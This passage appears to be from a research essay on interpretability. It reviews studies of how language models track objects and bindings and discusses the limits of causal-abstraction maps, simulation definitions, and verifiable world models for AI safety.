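Language models trained on ordinary text also have to keep track of objects. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models stories about seven boxes. A story lists what each box contains, then describes changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

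A program would naturally store the contents of all seven boxes and update them after each sentence. To test whether the models do this, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations, and applied them at the last word before the answer. In the language model CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

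The researchers conclude that the model collects the relevant facts once it knows which box the question is about, instead of building a representation of all the boxes as it reads. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their small network, where their best probe recovered the values of all the variables at once for only 8.9% of program states. In both studies, the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

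Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined what happens when two boxes swap contents. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the story then swaps them. If someone asks what is in Box R, two simple programs give the right answer:

```
Update the boxes               Work back from the question

R = rabbit                     notes: R has rabbit, S has sock
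S = sock                       notes: R and S swapped
swap R and S                   question: what is in R?
answer: R, which is sock       R swapped with S, and S had sock: answer sock
```

The researchers swapped activations between stories and found that four language models mostly behave like the program on the right. Information about the sock came straight from where the story first mentioned it. Information about which box to look up came from the sentence about the swap, and the models used it mainly when they answered.

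In one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly. The full model answered all of them correctly, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34% correctly, about the same as guessing among three boxes. Some of the selected heads seemed to encode the answer's place rather than the object itself. When the researchers replaced these heads' attention patterns with those from a story in which the answer was in a different place, the model's preference shifted to the object at that place in the original story and hardly at all towards the other story's objects.

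A map that reads "what is in Box R" from the activations therefore has to change as the story goes on. The answer depends on the activations at the word "rabbit" before the swap and on those at the word "sock" after it. If the model doesn't compute a box's contents until it is asked about them, there may be no activations we can change to intervene on those contents earlier. A target program that computes values only when they are needed, as OmegaC does, would fit these models better than one that updates every box.

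Tang and colleagues also found that a model's method can be less sensible than a program's. When an object is removed from a box in a story, the models mark the object with a tag that makes them less likely to name it anywhere. This should cause mistakes if, for example, two boxes each contain an apple and only one apple is removed. The researchers used the tag to predict several kinds of mistake and confirmed that the models make them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem. A map that treated the tag as the person's concept of removal would seem correct until it was tested on a story in which the two differ.

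### Does the method hold for longer lists?

A loop in a program treats the twentieth object the same way as the second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether language models do too, using lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, had suggested that models store the position of the right pair, here the fourth, and use it to retrieve the answer.

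The researchers tested this against two other possibilities by copying activations from a second list: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Each possibility predicts a different answer to the original question.

| What the copied activations store | Their content | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the pair | Second | Jam |
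| The name in the question | Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |

When the list had 20 groups of words, position alone was enough only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position explained about 20% of the models' answers, and the models relied more on the name and the pointer. Nine models from three families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

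Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that combines all three. It scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the language model's probabilities. A causal model that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. So a map that identified "which pair" with position would work when there are three pairs but fail when there are twenty.

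The better causal model is still not a general program that works for every list length. The researchers fitted it to lists of 20, with separate weights for the name and the pointer at each place, so a list of 21 would need new weights. The balance also changed when they added filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

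*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that both people and language models track objects less accurately as situations become more complicated, and that large enough models do better than people. A program that tracks every object perfectly would therefore be a poor description of either. But if an AI and a person lose track of different objects, an object the person tracks would sometimes have no counterpart in the AI's model, even under a correct map.

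### Checking a map for any number of objects

Even if we find a map, we can't test it on every number of objects. If we can place each block at any of ten positions and choose whether to push it, one block allows 20 interventions, two allow 400, and five allow 3.2 million. Random testing helps only if the tests include the cases where the map fails.

Méloux and colleagues report that their error score can stabilize with as few as 30 random interventions, but 30 may be far too few here. Suppose we choose the number of blocks for each test by flipping a coin until it lands heads and counting the flips. On average, only one test in 1,024 will have more than ten blocks. If a map fails only with more than ten blocks, 30 tests have a 97% chance of missing the fault.

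If we knew that the network applied the same mechanism to each new object, we could check that mechanism and how the network repeats it instead of testing every number, much as we can check a loop by reading its code. Wu and colleagues found a hint of such reuse in one attention head, which carried the number along both the second and the third step of a chain. The results for longer lists are evidence against reuse, since the models changed methods in the middle of the list.

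Another difficulty is that many programs behave in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of comparing two pairs of items. One program checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another checks whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four items, and stores both results. The second program never stores whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this, because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored results agree. A reversible map therefore turns either program into the other.

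To say that a network runs one program and not another, we have to decide which changes count as changing a single thing. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, any explanation of a system as a computation involves such a choice, at least implicitly. No method can always determine whether two programs give the same answers, for much the same reason that no method can always find the arrows in a program's graph.

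Researchers also haven't settled which program describes a person's intuitive theory. Psychologists disagree about how much people simulate and how much they rely on rules. A program in memo and a program in WebPPL can predict the same judgments but allow different interventions. To test whether an AI's model maps onto a person's program, researchers must first choose the program and decide whether the target is a model of one situation, the procedure that builds such models, or the language for writing them. If the mapping fails, the AI's model may lack something, or the chosen program may describe the person badly.

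### Simulation for an observer

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) proposes the causal abstractive simulation hypothesis, under which a system simulates something to an observer if the observer's model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the system. The same system can therefore simulate something to one observer and not to another.

Simmons's example is a language model that simulates a coin toss. The observer thinks of a coin as being in one of two hidden states before it lands, one that leads to heads and one that leads to tails, each with probability 1/2. They type a request such as "flip a coin" and interpret the word "Heads" as the coin landing heads. The simulation succeeds if the language model's words, interpreted this way, have the same probabilities as the observer's coin. If the probabilities differ slightly, it can still count as an approximate simulation.

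A language model's simulation of a coin flip can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned about coins. Suppose it gives "Heads" a probability of 51% and "Tails" a probability of 49%. The simulation is nearly perfect if the software picks words at random with these probabilities, but if it always picks the most probable word, the coin lands heads every time.

Under the hypothesis, an abstraction map explicitly needs a particular person's model as its target. But Simmons doesn't argue for the hypothesis in this paper or consider interventions on the coin. Without interventions, the example tests only whether two sets of probabilities match. A language model could pass this test by imitating a list of results, without containing anything that plays the role of the coin's hidden state.

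The observer in this account also interprets only the system's outputs. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a fake picture could simulate a safe diamond perfectly well for someone watching the screen. A definition of simulation can reasonably allow this, since films and games simulate things that aren't there. But a successful simulation then doesn't tell us whether the AI's own model agrees with what the person sees.

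### Writing the AI's model as a program

We could require the AI's model of the world to be a program from the start, instead of searching a network for one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this idea, in which an AI system should come with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People could inspect the world model if it were a readable probabilistic program.

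For the wooden bar, such a program might look like this:

```
segments A, B, C, D at positions 3, 4, 5, 6
each joint breaks with probability 0.01
blocks = groups of segments that intact joints connect
a block falls if its centre is at 6 or beyond
```

Suppose the specification requires the chance that any block falls to be at most 2%. Because of the bar's position, a block falls if and only if the joint between C and D breaks, so the verifier can prove that the chance is 1%. The person can also read in the third line that pieces count as blocks, so nobody has to search for a block in a network's activations.

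The most direct objection is that the proof is only as accurate as the program. If the table can tilt and the program doesn't include tilting, the real chance of a fall could be much higher than 1%. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that we can't expect strong guarantees about the physical world, partly because our models of it aren't detailed and accurate enough. A defender can reply that the program could include a margin for unknown causes, but someone would have to estimate the size of that margin.

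Readable code can also mislead. Suppose the third line counted only groups of at least two segments as blocks. The verifier would then prove that the chance of a block falling is zero, although D would still end up on the floor one time in a hundred. Someone skimming the program might see the word "block" and miss the difference. The problem is easy to catch in a four-line program, but a program describing a factory or a hospital would contain thousands of such definitions.

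Small programs for single situations, like those Wong and colleagues' system writes for sports tournaments, are more practical to read. If such a program let an injury affect only one match, a reader could spot the error because most people know how injuries work. Readers would have more trouble noticing a missing line about something the AI knows and they don't.

That problem remains as long as a neural network writes the program or chooses the actions. The network may have learned that this kind of table tilts but leave tilting out of the program. To find the omission, we would have to compare the program with what the network has learned, which again requires mapping the network's activations to the program's objects and causes.
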